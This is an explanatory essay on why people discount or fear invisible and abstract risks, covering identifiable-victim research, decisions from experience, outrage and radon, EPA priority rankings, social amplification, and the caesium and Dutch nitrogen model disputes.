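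The average may still be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Lee and Feeley saw no serious sign of this bias, but Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed their data with a method designed to correct for it and found a correlation of 0.002. They then repeated two of the Rokia experiments with about a thousand people online and again found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the original study and classes it as failed.

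Their participants gave hypothetical money, and people may well be more careful with real money they have just earned. But Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) tested real fundraising letters and also found that letters about an identifiable victim raised no more than letters with statistics. In a related study, *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying the victim mattered mostly when there was only one, who then attracted far more donations. But when other researchers repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, people were no more willing to help one sick child than eight, whether or not they saw the children's names and photographs.

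*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people in total, gives the idea more support, because it found that people help less as the group of victims grows. But this is a slightly different question from whether identifying a victim increases helping, and the result, like Lee and Feeley's average, depends on which studies were published. The large experiments by independent teams are better evidence, and they suggest that identifying a victim has very little or no effect in most settings.

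Maier and colleagues think their participants were insensitive to scale, since they offered about as much for one girl as for millions of people. If so, people can respond as strongly to a statistic as to one identified person. But 2,000 expected cancers may also concern them no more than 20, which is another problem for those who warn of abstract risks. This is partly because a total is hard to judge on its own. Small and colleagues cite earlier research in which people cared much more about ten deaths in a community of 200 than about ten deaths among many millions, because a proportion is easier to judge than a number of lives. The 20 extra cases in the invented town look alarming when compared with a street of 200 people, but trivial when compared with the town's other cancers.

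### Twenty years without a disaster

The claim about experience has held up much better. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared people who read the probabilities of outcomes with people who had to discover them by drawing samples on a computer. In one problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2). Of those who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled. This difference between choices based on stated probabilities and choices based on experience is called the description-experience gap.

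Most of the gap comes from small samples. People typically drew about 15 times, or seven or eight times from each option. The chance of never seeing the big loss in seven draws from the gamble is 0.9 to the power of 7, or 48%, so almost half of the participants would have had no reason to think a big loss was possible.

The same arithmetic applies to real disasters. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, independent of what happened the year before. For someone who lives there for 20 years:

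Chance of seeing no flood = 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If 1,000 towns each had a 1% chance of flooding in any year, then over 20 years about 818 would have no flood, 165 would have one, and 17 would have two or more. Residents who relied on their own experience would put the yearly risk at zero in the 818 towns and at one in twenty, five times too high, in the 165. The estimates across all the towns would average out to the true risk, but no town's own estimate would be correct. Someone would have to live in one of these towns for 69 years to have a 50% chance of seeing a flood. So experience leads most people to underestimate a rare danger and a minority to overestimate it, even if they remember everything and reason well from what they have seen.

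Flood insurance sales roughly fit the idea that people respond less to numbers than to stories and experience. Gallagher (2014) found that the number of policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a large flood, then slowly fell back to its earlier level, although the probability of another flood had presumably not changed much. Sales also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had stayed dry but where people watched the same television stations, so people can respond to a disaster they have only seen on the news.

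Psychologists have debated whether the gap persists once everyone has seen a representative sample. Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the original result to sampling error, meaning that people had not seen the rare outcome often enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not fully explain it. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause, but that a smaller gap remained without them. The distinction hardly matters for floods or reactor accidents, because nobody lives long enough to collect a representative sample.

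The participants who read the probabilities took the rare loss more seriously than those who learned from experience. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion people often draw from these results, that numbers have little effect. Other experiments had long shown that people who are told about an unlikely outcome tend to give it more weight than its probability warrants. A risk figure can therefore help correct the sense of safety people get when a rare event has never happened to them, provided that they keep the figure in mind.

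Experience can change how people respond to odds they already know. In one experiment, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to choose the certain loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, most had switched to the gamble. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) gave some participants a warning at the beginning and others the same warning only after a run of safe choices. Those warned late went on taking more risks, even though both groups by then had the same information. Most warnings about abstract risks also come late, after people have spent years drinking the water or living by the river.

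The households in Bangladesh had also used their wells for years without obvious harm, and many still switched after an unsafe result. A good warning can evidently outweigh years of seemingly safe use, especially if it concerns a particular well and there is another nearby. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* suggests studying how learning from descriptions and learning from experience interact, since people may learn about a risk from either, both or neither.

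Floods at least give a clear signal when they come, but a solvent in the groundwater gives none. A resident could drink the water for a lifetime without learning anything about the risk from experience. This makes the solvent a harder case than those in the experiments, where every draw had a visible result. Residents have only the description to go on, so they are not underweighting an outcome they have seldom seen.

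### Why global warming was not frightening in 2006

Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, applied this research to climate change to explain why, in her view, the citizens and governments of many countries showed little concern. She argued that worry drives people to manage a risk, and that without it they take no precautions. In most places, few people had yet experienced serious consequences of warming, and descriptions of delayed, statistical harm did not produce a strong gut reaction. In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010), she added that a gradual change in average conditions is hard to detect from personal experience because the weather varies so much from day to day.

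Weber suggested making future consequences more concrete, for example by simulating what would happen to people's home regions. But she warned in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* that more concern about warming could reduce concern about other risks, and that worry may be necessary but not sufficient for protective action. The householders who knew their radon readings and did nothing fit the second warning, although nobody knows how many of them were worried.

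Her account predicts that concern will rise as more people live through heatwaves, fires and floods. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers on whether such experiences change opinions about climate change and found mixed results, with some support for a weak effect. One reason is that a hot summer counts as experience of climate change only for someone who already accepts the scientific description. Similarly, people saw the dying German forests as an industrial risk only when they stopped blaming beetles. The laboratory finding about rare events is solid, but it applies less well to climate change because people have to interpret the weather, whereas in the experiments they are told what each outcome is.

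Weber's account also doesn't easily explain why so many Americans worry about polluted drinking water, when hardly any of them have noticed pollution in their own tap water. Some descriptions clearly do alarm people. Dread and the sense that somebody is to blame probably help explain why those descriptions alarm people when others don't.

### Why reviews of stories and statistics disagree

Communication researchers have compared stories with statistics for decades, but their meta-analyses disagree about which persuades better. Allen and Preiss (1997) found that statistical evidence was somewhat more persuasive. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) found that in health messages, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that stories were more persuasive when the issue involved a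 severe threat, people's health or their own situation, and that statistics were more persuasive when people were less emotionally involved.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the reviews included different topics and outcomes, and an overall average mostly reflects whatever mixture researchers happened to study. Most readers appear to understand that a thousand cases are better evidence than one of whether a claim is true. But when people are deciding what to do about a serious threat to themselves, a single case can influence them more than it should.

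In *The narrative bias revisited* (2015), Betsch, Haase and colleagues found that whether people relied more on a statistic or on personal accounts depended on the question they answered first. They told 277 German students about a vaccine against an invented disease and gave the probability of side effects as either 5% or 40%. The students then read 20 online forum posts, in which either one or eight people reported side effects. Some students first estimated the probability of side effects. They mostly repeated the figure they had been given, which influenced their answers about five times as much as the posts did. Others first judged how risky the vaccination was, and they relied more on the posts than on the figure. The risk ratings predicted whether students said they would get vaccinated better than the probability estimates did.

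So the students could understand and report the number, but it had less influence on the judgement that mattered more for their decision. This helps explain why a more accurate account of the dose-response relation did not lead more Bangladeshi households to change wells, although the students were deciding about an imaginary vaccine and none of them had to act.

Stories also last longer in memory. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people either a statistic or a story about how well others had liked a product, then asked for their beliefs immediately and again a day later. After a day, the statistic's effect on beliefs had shrunk by 73% and the story's by 32%. Product reviews are very different from arsenic, but forgetting was also a problem for well owners in Maine and Bangladesh. A painted spout avoids this problem because nobody has to remember a number.

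"Statistics" is too broad a category, because the same figure can sound different depending on how it is presented. Skubisz, Reimer and Hoffrage give the example of breast cancer screening in *Communicating Quantitative Risk Information*. Out of 1,000 women over 40, about four will die of the disease within ten years without screening and about three with it. It is correct to call this either a 25% reduction in the risk of dying of breast cancer or a reduction of 1 in 1,000. Patients are more likely to want a treatment, and funding agencies are more willing to pay for research on it, when its benefit is described the first way.

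There are even more ways to describe the risk in the town with the solvent. Its water raises the lifetime risk of cancer from 40% to 40.1%, a relative increase of a quarter of one per cent. That same increase means about 20 more people get cancer. If all the extra cases were kidney cancers, the town would have nearly 6% more of that disease than expected. A campaigner and a water company could each write an accurate leaflet and leave residents with very different impressions. If one of these leaflets failed to move people, that would be little evidence about whether numbers in general can.

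### Does the danger seem too far away?

The last part of the psychological explanation is distance. Trope and Liberman (2010) argued that people think more abstractly about things that seem psychologically distant because they are far off in time or space, happen to people unlike themselves, or may not happen at all. The theory clearly seemed to apply to climate change, since its worst effects are uncertain and will fall largely on later generations and poorer countries. It seemed to follow that campaigners should make the problem feel less distant.

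Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion surveys from around the world and found that majorities generally already see climate change as happening now and affecting the place where they live. They also found that people who see it as distant do not reliably do less about it, and that most experiments that made it seem closer did not lead people to do more.

In an earlier British survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned, as the theory predicts. But those who expected serious effects on distant developing countries were also more willing to act. People can evidently care about harm to strangers, and for those who do, stressing local effects may leave out what matters most to them.

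People still feel some distance from these risks. In recent surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, about seven in ten Americans said global warming will harm future generations, but fewer than half said it will harm them personally. The well owners in Maine felt much the same about arsenic in the water directly under their houses. They probably did not lack closeness in the theory's sense. People often think a known danger will affect others more than themselves, and a map or a picture of a local flood does not necessarily change that. A test of their own well at least shows whether the danger affects them.

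### From sympathy to political action

Most of these experiments measure donations, feelings or intentions a few minutes after people read a leaflet. Reducing abstract risks usually requires laws, and what raises donations may not raise support for laws. Earlier research that Hart and colleagues review even suggests the reverse. Shanto Iyengar found that people supported welfare programmes more after seeing figures on poverty in the United States than after seeing a report about one poor person. A single case may lead people to ask what that person did wrong. In another experiment, readers of a news story about many threatened polar bears supported climate policy more than readers of a story about one bear, but were no more willing to change their own habits.

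Hart and colleagues measured private and political responses together. In their first experiment, 924 Americans read an appeal about one poor mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother along with the millions. They said how they felt, what they would donate, whether they supported three bills in Congress, and whether they would write to their representative or join a march. The number of victims made no significant difference to any of these responses, though people supported the bills far more when the mothers were American than when they were Kenyan. The second experiment also found no effect of the number of victims on policy support. Both experiments were large enough to detect a modest effect but could have missed one as small as the average effect Lee and Feeley reported. People who say they would join a march also may not go.

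Experience has had a clearer effect on actual votes. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) compared Californian neighbourhoods before and after wildfires and found that support for environmental ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points in those within about five kilometres of a fire. The increase was concentrated in Democratic areas, with almost no increase in Republican ones. Even with a danger this vivid, the political effect depended on what people already believed.

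The psychological explanation is therefore strongest on experience. People who judge by their own experience will usually underrate a rare danger, and would do so even without emotions. Stories probably affect how much risk people feel and what they remember more than statistics do, at least when the threat is severe and personal. The evidence is now poor that a single victim moves people more than a statistic, or that climate change fails to worry people because it seems remote. None of these findings comes close to showing that people ignore numbers.

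If a child's name and photograph add little to an appeal, Janey Ensminger's story may have mattered in Congress because her father campaigned for years, an effect that no leaflet experiment could detect. Nobody campaigns like that for a statistical victim, because her family can't be identified.

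## Why are some invisible risks feared and others ignored?

In 1986, New Jersey officials planned to move soil contaminated with old radium waste to a quarry in the township of Vernon. Thousands of people protested, and the state dropped the plan. Part of the danger from such soil is radon, a radioactive gas that forms as radium decays and can cause lung cancer. Radon also seeps into houses from natural uranium in the ground, and some homes in northern New Jersey had high levels of it. But Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz (1987) found more apathy than alarm among homeowners there. Radon is invisible and odorless whether it comes from industrial waste or bedrock, so invisibility cannot explain why people feared one source and mostly ignored the other.

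### Nuclear power and X-rays

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and a small group of risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Both can expose people to radiation they cannot perceive, so the lay respondents were evidently not reacting to radiation itself.

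League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so they weren't simply overestimating the yearly death toll. Many expected a reactor disaster to kill a large number of people, which explains some of the difference. But disasters matter little for most of the other hazards, so the researchers looked for further explanations.

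They asked people to rate each hazard on nine scales, such as how voluntary it is, how much control people have over it, how new it is, how soon the harm appears and how much dread it causes. This approach, which treats perceived risk as something to measure with rating scales, is called the psychometric method. The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and found that many of the scales rose and fell together. Hazards that people considered involuntary, for example, also tended to strike them as uncontrollable. A statistical technique called factor analysis can replace a group of overlapping scales with a single score:

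Factor score of a hazard = sum of (weight of each scale × the hazard's standardised rating on it)

Factor analysis weights the original ratings to produce a few scores that preserve as much of their pattern as possible. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) shows the result for 81 hazards rated on 18 characteristics. The most important factor, dread risk, combines dread, lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Another factor, unknown risk, covers hazards that people cannot observe, that are new or poorly understood, and whose harm is delayed.

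Radioactive waste scores high on both dread and unknown risk, and bicycles score low on both. Dynamite is dreaded but well understood. Water chlorination, the most useful case here, scores high on unknown risk but low on dread, although it leaves invisible by-products in the tap water of millions of people. Lay people's ratings of overall risk followed dread much more closely than unknown risk, while experts' ratings mostly followed expected deaths.

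Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists that Slovic reviewed, states that people fear a risk more if it is hard to understand, and even more if it is also invisible. But judging by chlorinated water, invisibility probably adds to fear only when people already have another reason to be afraid.

The method is good at showing which hazards people see as similar, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. People may judge nuclear power risky because it seems uncontrollable, or call it uncontrollable because they already think it is dangerous. A general dislike of the technology could also produce both answers. The correlations are between average ratings for each hazard, and averaging hides differences between individuals. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the usual characteristics explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the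 variation in individual ratings, much less than the analyses of averages suggest. The early samples were also small and came from one American city.

### Hazard plus outrage

Peter Sandman, a communication researcher who became a consultant to companies and government agencies, turned this research into a slogan. According to Sandman (1993), in *Responding to Community Outrage*, experts use "risk" to mean the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, which he renames "hazard". He gives the name "outrage" to everything else that makes a risk upsetting, and writes:

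Risk = hazard + outrage

Sandman does not mean the plus sign literally, and he tells technical readers to think of risk as some function of hazard and outrage. He lists 12 main sources of outrage. People are more upset by a risk if it is imposed on them, industrial, unfamiliar, dreaded, unfairly distributed or under someone else's control, and if they distrust those responsible or cannot get an answer from them. He illustrates the first point with a ski trip, which becomes an assault if someone drags you up the mountain and pushes you down the same slope. Natural radon has almost none of these features. It comes from the ground under a familiar house, nobody put it there, and the owner can decide whether and when to deal with it.

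Sandman says that if you ranked hazards by how many people they kill and again by how much they upset people, the correlation between the rankings would be about 0.2. Squaring that gives 0.04, so deaths would account for 4% of the variation in how upset people are. His book gives no source for the figure, so it is best read as a rough impression.

Some of his factors have better support than others. Sandman and Nieman Reports both include an identifiable victim, but that effect has held up poorly in large replications. The evidence for familiarity is suggestive. Nieman Reports notes that in 2000, 85% of Germans thought mad cow disease a serious threat after a handful of cases in cattle, compared with 40% of people in Britain, where it had killed more than 100 people. But Britain had also spent years tightening its rules on beef. Sandman (2012), in *Managing Risk Familiarity*, observes that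 people who live closest to a controversial factory often object less than those further away, though they may also get more of the benefits.

His most important claim is that people usually overestimate a hazard because they are outraged, and not the other way round. If so, a company that explains the numbers more clearly will achieve little until it addresses the outrage. A survey cannot establish which causes the other, but an experiment can at least vary the outrage while holding the danger constant.

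### The radon experiments

In June 1993, Sandman, Neil Weinstein and a colleague sent invented newspaper stories and a questionnaire to homeowners in North and South Carolina, and 1,402 returned the questionnaire. Each story described radiation in the homes of a fictional neighbourhood. In one, the source was natural radon. In another, somebody had illegally made concrete for the houses from sand that had covered spent nuclear fuel, and the story gave readers reasons to distrust a state official. In the third, the sand in the concrete turned out to contain natural uranium. Participants then received a radiation reading for their imaginary home from an independent university expert, along with the lifetime risk of lung cancer. Some also got a chart that showed their reading on a scale, alongside the level at which EPA recommends action and the risks of some other diseases. The researchers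 added up each participant's answers about danger, worry, fear and the chance of getting cancer to give a score from 4 to 23.

| Story | Risk of lung cancer | Perceived threat, risk figure only | Perceived threat, with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural radon | 40 in 1,000 | 13.88 | 15.76 |
| Nuclear waste | 1 in 100,000 | 12.57 | 10.45 |
| Natural uranium in sand | 1 in 100,000 | 9.76 | 7.63 |

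People given only the risk figure found the nuclear waste almost as threatening as radon that was 4,000 times more dangerous, and the small difference could have been due to chance. They were equally inclined in both cases to pay for repairs or move out. When the risks were identical, the outrage in the nuclear waste story added nearly three points compared with natural uranium. Raising the radon risk tenfold, to 400 in 1,000, added only 2.3 points.

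Compared with the psychometric ratings, this is better evidence that outrage can make a danger seem larger. It does not show which part of the nuclear waste story caused the effect, because the story combined an industrial source, a crime and an untrustworthy official. The participants were also only imagining the house, and they had a few minutes to get angry, whereas a real dispute lasts months or years.

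The chart helped, raising the perceived threat from radon by about two points and lowering the perceived threat from nuclear waste by about as much. Other participants got no risk figure and learned only that their reading was 20 times higher than normal outdoor levels, or 200 times lower. This worked about as well as the chart, although a comparison with normal levels doesn't show how harmful the reading is. So the outraged readers were still willing to listen to numbers. They had apparently had trouble with a bare "1 in 100,000" because they had nothing to compare it with, and people have the same difficulty with a total number of deaths.

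People who take radon seriously may still not test for it. Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998) studied this in an experiment with nearly 1,900 homeowners in Columbus, Ohio. Some were undecided about testing their home, while others had decided to test but had not yet done so. The researchers showed some homeowners a video arguing that high radon levels were common in local homes. Others saw a video about how simple testing was and received a form for ordering a kit, and another group got both videos and the form.

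Among homeowners who already intended to test, about 8% ordered a kit without either message, 10% after the warning, and 33% after receiving the instructions and form. The warning was more useful for undecided homeowners, raising the share who moved closer to testing from 19% to 42%. But hardly any of them ordered a kit unless they also got the form, in which case about 19% did.

Some apparent indifference to radon is therefore just unfinished paperwork, which a more frightening message does little to fix. The comparison with Vernon is also imperfect, because residents there wanted the state to call off a plan, whereas a homeowner with radon has to buy a test and perhaps pay a contractor. People may find it easier to be angry about a risk that somebody else would have to fix.

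### What EPA staff ranked highest

In 1987, EPA's *Unfinished Business* compared 31 environmental problems the agency might work on. About 75 EPA managers and experts spent a year ranking the problems separately for cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems and effects such as damage to buildings. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) compared their conclusions with Roper polls from 1984 to 1986. The two lists use slightly different categories, but the disagreements are obvious.

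| Problem | EPA staff | Public (rank out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High (1) |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High (3) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4) |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium (6) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, including radon | Low (10) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11) |
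| Global warming | High for ecosystems, low for health | Low (15) |

Most of these risks are invisible, but only some of the invisible ones frightened the public. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, suggested in EPA Journal that people underrated the risks from indoor air pollution and consumer products because the sources are familiar, useful and hard to blame on anyone, while hazardous waste is an intrusion with an obvious scapegoat. He thought global warming was a special case because its effects lay far in the future and few people had heard much about it.

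The public's answers were less confused than the ranking suggests. In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. That fits the staff's view that waste sites were dangerous in certain places but affected relatively few people. Much of the disagreement was about whether a severe local danger should count as a national priority.

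EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the ranking by its own experts. EPA's Science Advisory Board had 39 scientists and other experts review the study behind that ranking. GAO later cited the board's conclusion that the agency's funding also followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments. The decisions affected a lot of money, since EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) put public and private spending on environmental protection at about $100 billion a year.

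Public concern probably influenced EPA's spending indirectly, through the laws Congress passed. Morgenstern (1987) explains in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* that Congress had given EPA nine major laws with more goals than it could afford to meet, many with deadlines. Budget discussions dealt mostly with small changes to existing programmes, which had staff, data and supporters that a new problem lacked. EPA did not even have clear legal authority over indoor air pollution. Once the laws were in force, EPA would have kept funding the existing programmes for a while even if people had stopped worrying.

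The ranking also covered only the risks that remained after existing controls. If heavy EPA spending makes waste sites safer, they will rank as a small problem, but that wouldn't prove the spending was wasted. *Unfinished Business* acknowledged this. To decide where to spend the next dollar, officials would also need to know how much risk it would remove, which Morgenstern says the study deliberately left out.

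### How a society turns a signal up or down

Individuals' ratings of risks explain little about why a particular contaminant becomes a national scandal. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework borrowed from communications engineering. An accident or a laboratory finding sends out a signal, which scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends pass on. Each of them drops some parts, stresses others and adds an interpretation, and the signal can grow stronger or weaker. Kasperson and colleagues name indoor radon, smoking and a cancer-causing mould toxin in peanut butter as risks that society played down.

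People's reactions then have effects of their own, known in the framework as ripples. The radiation released at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident ruined the finances of the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and more opposition to reactors around the world. A small accident can matter a great deal if people take it as a sign that the operators do not understand or control the technology. Similarly, people can take an official statement that a contaminant poses very little risk as a sign that officials don't care.

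The selection of which risks get public attention can begin with scientists. When EPA assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide (EDB) in 1984, the country was already anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on EDB in food and groundwater, although it knew people were also breathing in significant amounts from leaded petrol. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air.

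This list is helpful for deciding where to look, but it is not yet an explanation. Saying that society "amplified" or "attenuated" a risk only describes whether the public reacted more or less strongly than experts expected. It doesn't predict which will happen. Kasperson and colleagues admit this, calling their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving open whether a full theory could ever predict public responses.

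Other researchers objected to the amplification metaphor itself. Steve Rayner (1988) argued that it makes communication sound too much like electronics, with a message that exists before anyone interprets it. Arie Rip (1988) worried that it would encourage officials to treat strong public reactions as noise to suppress. Kasperson and colleagues say that there is no "true" risk for society to distort, but they start by asking why risks that experts consider minor cause so much concern, and it is hard to call something amplified without an original level to compare it with. Estimated lung cancer deaths provide one for radon, but it is much less clear what the proper level of concern would be in a dispute about whether a company should be allowed to put waste in somebody's town.

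### Whether the public is wrong

Slovic and others have defended lay judgements of risk, arguing that an expected number of deaths leaves out things that matter. Suppose one climber dies each year on a mountain, and a factory's waste kills one person a year in a nearby town. The climbers chose the danger and enjoyed the climb, while the townspeople did not agree to the risk and the factory made the profit. Someone can understand that the death tolls are equal and still reasonably want the government to deal with the factory first. *Unfinished Business* deliberately left out voluntariness and fairness, and Allen wrote in EPA Journal that many risk experts were coming to accept that considering them is rational.

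This is a good argument about what to regulate, but people also let it influence what they believe will happen to their bodies. Sandman offers a plausible reason. A resident may object to an incinerator because the company planned it in secret and never returned her calls, but the authorities will listen only to arguments about health. So she argues that it will make her family ill, and eventually comes to believe it. The Carolina experiment fits this account, because the threat score that rose with outrage included a question about the chance of getting lung cancer. Readers who distrusted the official would have had good reason to doubt official figures, but the readings came from the university expert, whom readers of both low-risk stories trusted about equally. The same dose of radiation does not cause more tumours when its source is illegal, although people then have reason to be angry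 and to sue.

Consent and fairness also do little to justify ignoring radon. Children sleeping in a house with high levels have not agreed to the risk, and neither, in any useful sense, have parents who have never ordered a test. Nobody is to blame for the gas because it is natural, but it is no less likely to cause cancer. Having nobody to blame does change what people can do, though. Residents in Vernon could oppose a plan and shout at officials, while a family with radon in the basement has nobody to be angry with and can only order a test kit, which they may forget to do.

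## Is it reasonable to discount a warning that rests on a model?

Ignoring a risk figure can be reasonable, because the model behind it may be wrong and officials have sometimes presented wrong models with great confidence. Two of the best examples of why the public might be cautious about models come from farming, one in the north of England and one in the Netherlands.

### Caesium on the Cumbrian fells

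In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. The government at first dismissed the possibility of any effects. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and told farmers the ban would last three weeks.

Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the level in their meat halves about every 12 days:

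Caesium after t days = starting level × 0.5^(t/12)

The agriculture ministry had found 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb. The limit was 1,000. The level would drop below the limit in a week and reach about 450 after three weeks, according to this formula.

The formula holds only if the lambs stop taking in caesium. Scientists expected them to, because caesium binds to the clay soils they had studied and little of it gets into new grass. But in the acid, peaty soil of the fells, caesium remains free for plants to absorb, so the sheep kept eating it. After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions ended in June 2012, 26 years after they began.

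The farmers also saw scientists ignore their knowledge of sheep. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne describes an experiment in which researchers spread a mineral that binds caesium on fenced plots of hillside and tested the sheep inside. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition behind a fence. The researchers went ahead, then quietly gave up for that reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, which is so scarce that one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Tests on live animals gave the farmers little confidence either. On one farm, 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the tester measured them again.

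The scientists were just as sure that the caesium came from Chernobyl and not from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast, where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same hills. They had good evidence, since fresh caesium from Chernobyl had a different mix of isotopes from old caesium. But many farmers remembered the secrecy about the fire and did not believe the scientists. Scientists later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the fire. Farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of it were also wrong, but they were right to doubt the official certainty. Wynne argues that it is rational to judge a scientific claim partly by how the institution behind it has behaved in the past.

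The expert predictions that failed in Cumbria were reassurances, although people often cite the case as a reason to doubt warnings. A farmer who had learned to distrust the ministry should have expected the contamination to last longer than the ministry said. The limit on caesium may have been too strict, at least by the end. After surveys in 2010 and 2011, consultants estimated that people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted areas would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well under the usual reference level of 1 millisievert. Because a model can overstate or understate a risk, doubt about it is a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes, both milder and worse. Expecting a milder outcome requires evidence that the model tends to exaggerate.

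Experts also go wrong by relying on too little data, leaving out causes such as human error, and trusting an analysis too much, as the risk researcher Ann Bostrom writes in *Risk Perceptions*. Their estimates of the probability of rare disasters are especially weak. *Improving Risk Communication* (National Research Council, 1989) points out that nuclear power was too new for experience to give an accurate estimate of the chance of a major accident, and that indirect methods gave very uncertain answers. Bostrom still thinks experts' predictions are often much more reliable than uninformed judgements, and that comparison is the one that matters when deciding whom to believe.

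### Nitrogen in the Netherlands

Dutch farmers had a different complaint, that the state used a model to decide who could have a permit. Manure gives off ammonia, and engines and factories give off nitrogen oxides. Some of this nitrogen settles invisibly on nature reserves, where it fertilises the poor soils that heath and bog plants need.

To estimate the damage, officials start with the number of animals and multiply it by the nitrogen each one excretes and by the share that escapes into the air, which depends on the type of barn and how farmers spread the manure. A model called OPS then estimates where the wind carries the nitrogen and deposits it. For permits, a program called AERIUS Calculator works out how much nitrogen a project would add to each hectare of protected habitat. Officials compare the total with a critical value, above which the habitat may suffer. Instruments check parts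 of this calculation, and one network measures ammonia in the air of nature reserves. But no instrument can trace the nitrogen on a heath back to thousands of barns and roads.

On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that the permit system broke the EU's Habitats Directive. The judges objected that the government had granted permits based on uncertain future cuts in nitrogen; they did not object to the model itself. Permits for farms, houses and roads stalled. On 1 October about 2,200 tractors set off for The Hague, by the organisers' estimate, and traffic queues across the country exceeded 1,000 km, according to eSakal's *Dutch Farmers*. Farm organisations asked whether the calculations were sound, and parliament demanded a review.

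*Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020), the report of the Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, a review committee under Leen Hordijk, found the measurements and models good enough to estimate nitrogen deposition nationally and divide it among sectors. It said that measurements alone could not replace the models. But it found AERIUS Calculator unfit for deciding on permits. The program applied a threshold of 0.005 mol of nitrogen, or 0.07 grams, per hectare per year. That is about the weight of three grains of rice on an area larger than a football pitch. No instrument could detect so little at any distance from a barn, and the uncertainty in the calculation was many times larger than the threshold.

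The rules also favoured roads. The program counted nitrogen from traffic only if it landed within 5 km of the road, but set no such limit for barns. Yet about 70% of the ammonia and 90% of the nitrogen oxides are still in the air 20 km from their source.

So the farmers had good grounds to object to how the state used the model. The committee still thought a strict threshold was necessary for the time being, because amounts too small to measure can add up. If a thousand projects each added 0.9 mol to the same hectare, the total would be more than the most sensitive habitats can tolerate. The committee suggested that ambitious national targets for cutting emissions would make it possible to relax the threshold.

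The Mesdag Dairy Fund, which is on the farmers' side, questioned national estimates of how much nitrogen came from agriculture but eventually arrived at comparable figures, according to Universiteit Leiden (2022). A farmer could reasonably accept that Dutch livestock damage heathland and still reject a calculation of how much nitrogen his own barn adds to one hectare of it.

In 2025 agriculture minister Femke Wiersma, whose party grew out of the farmers' protests, complained that a "model reality" had got out of hand. She asked the Council of State for advice on raising the nitrogen threshold to 1 mol, 200 times the existing level. Below 1 mol, according to Rijksoverheid's *Rekenkundige ondergrens voor juridische toets naar Raad van State* (2025), nobody can link nitrogen to a source with enough certainty.

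The next government went further and, on 3 November 2026, sent parliament a bill that would replace the deposition targets with emission targets, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026). Farmers would have to cut emissions by 42 to 46% between 2019 and 2035. A higher threshold would follow on 1 July 2027, but only once the targets and measures are final and there are rules to stop deposition from rising in particular regions. The committee had proposed much the same bargain six years earlier.

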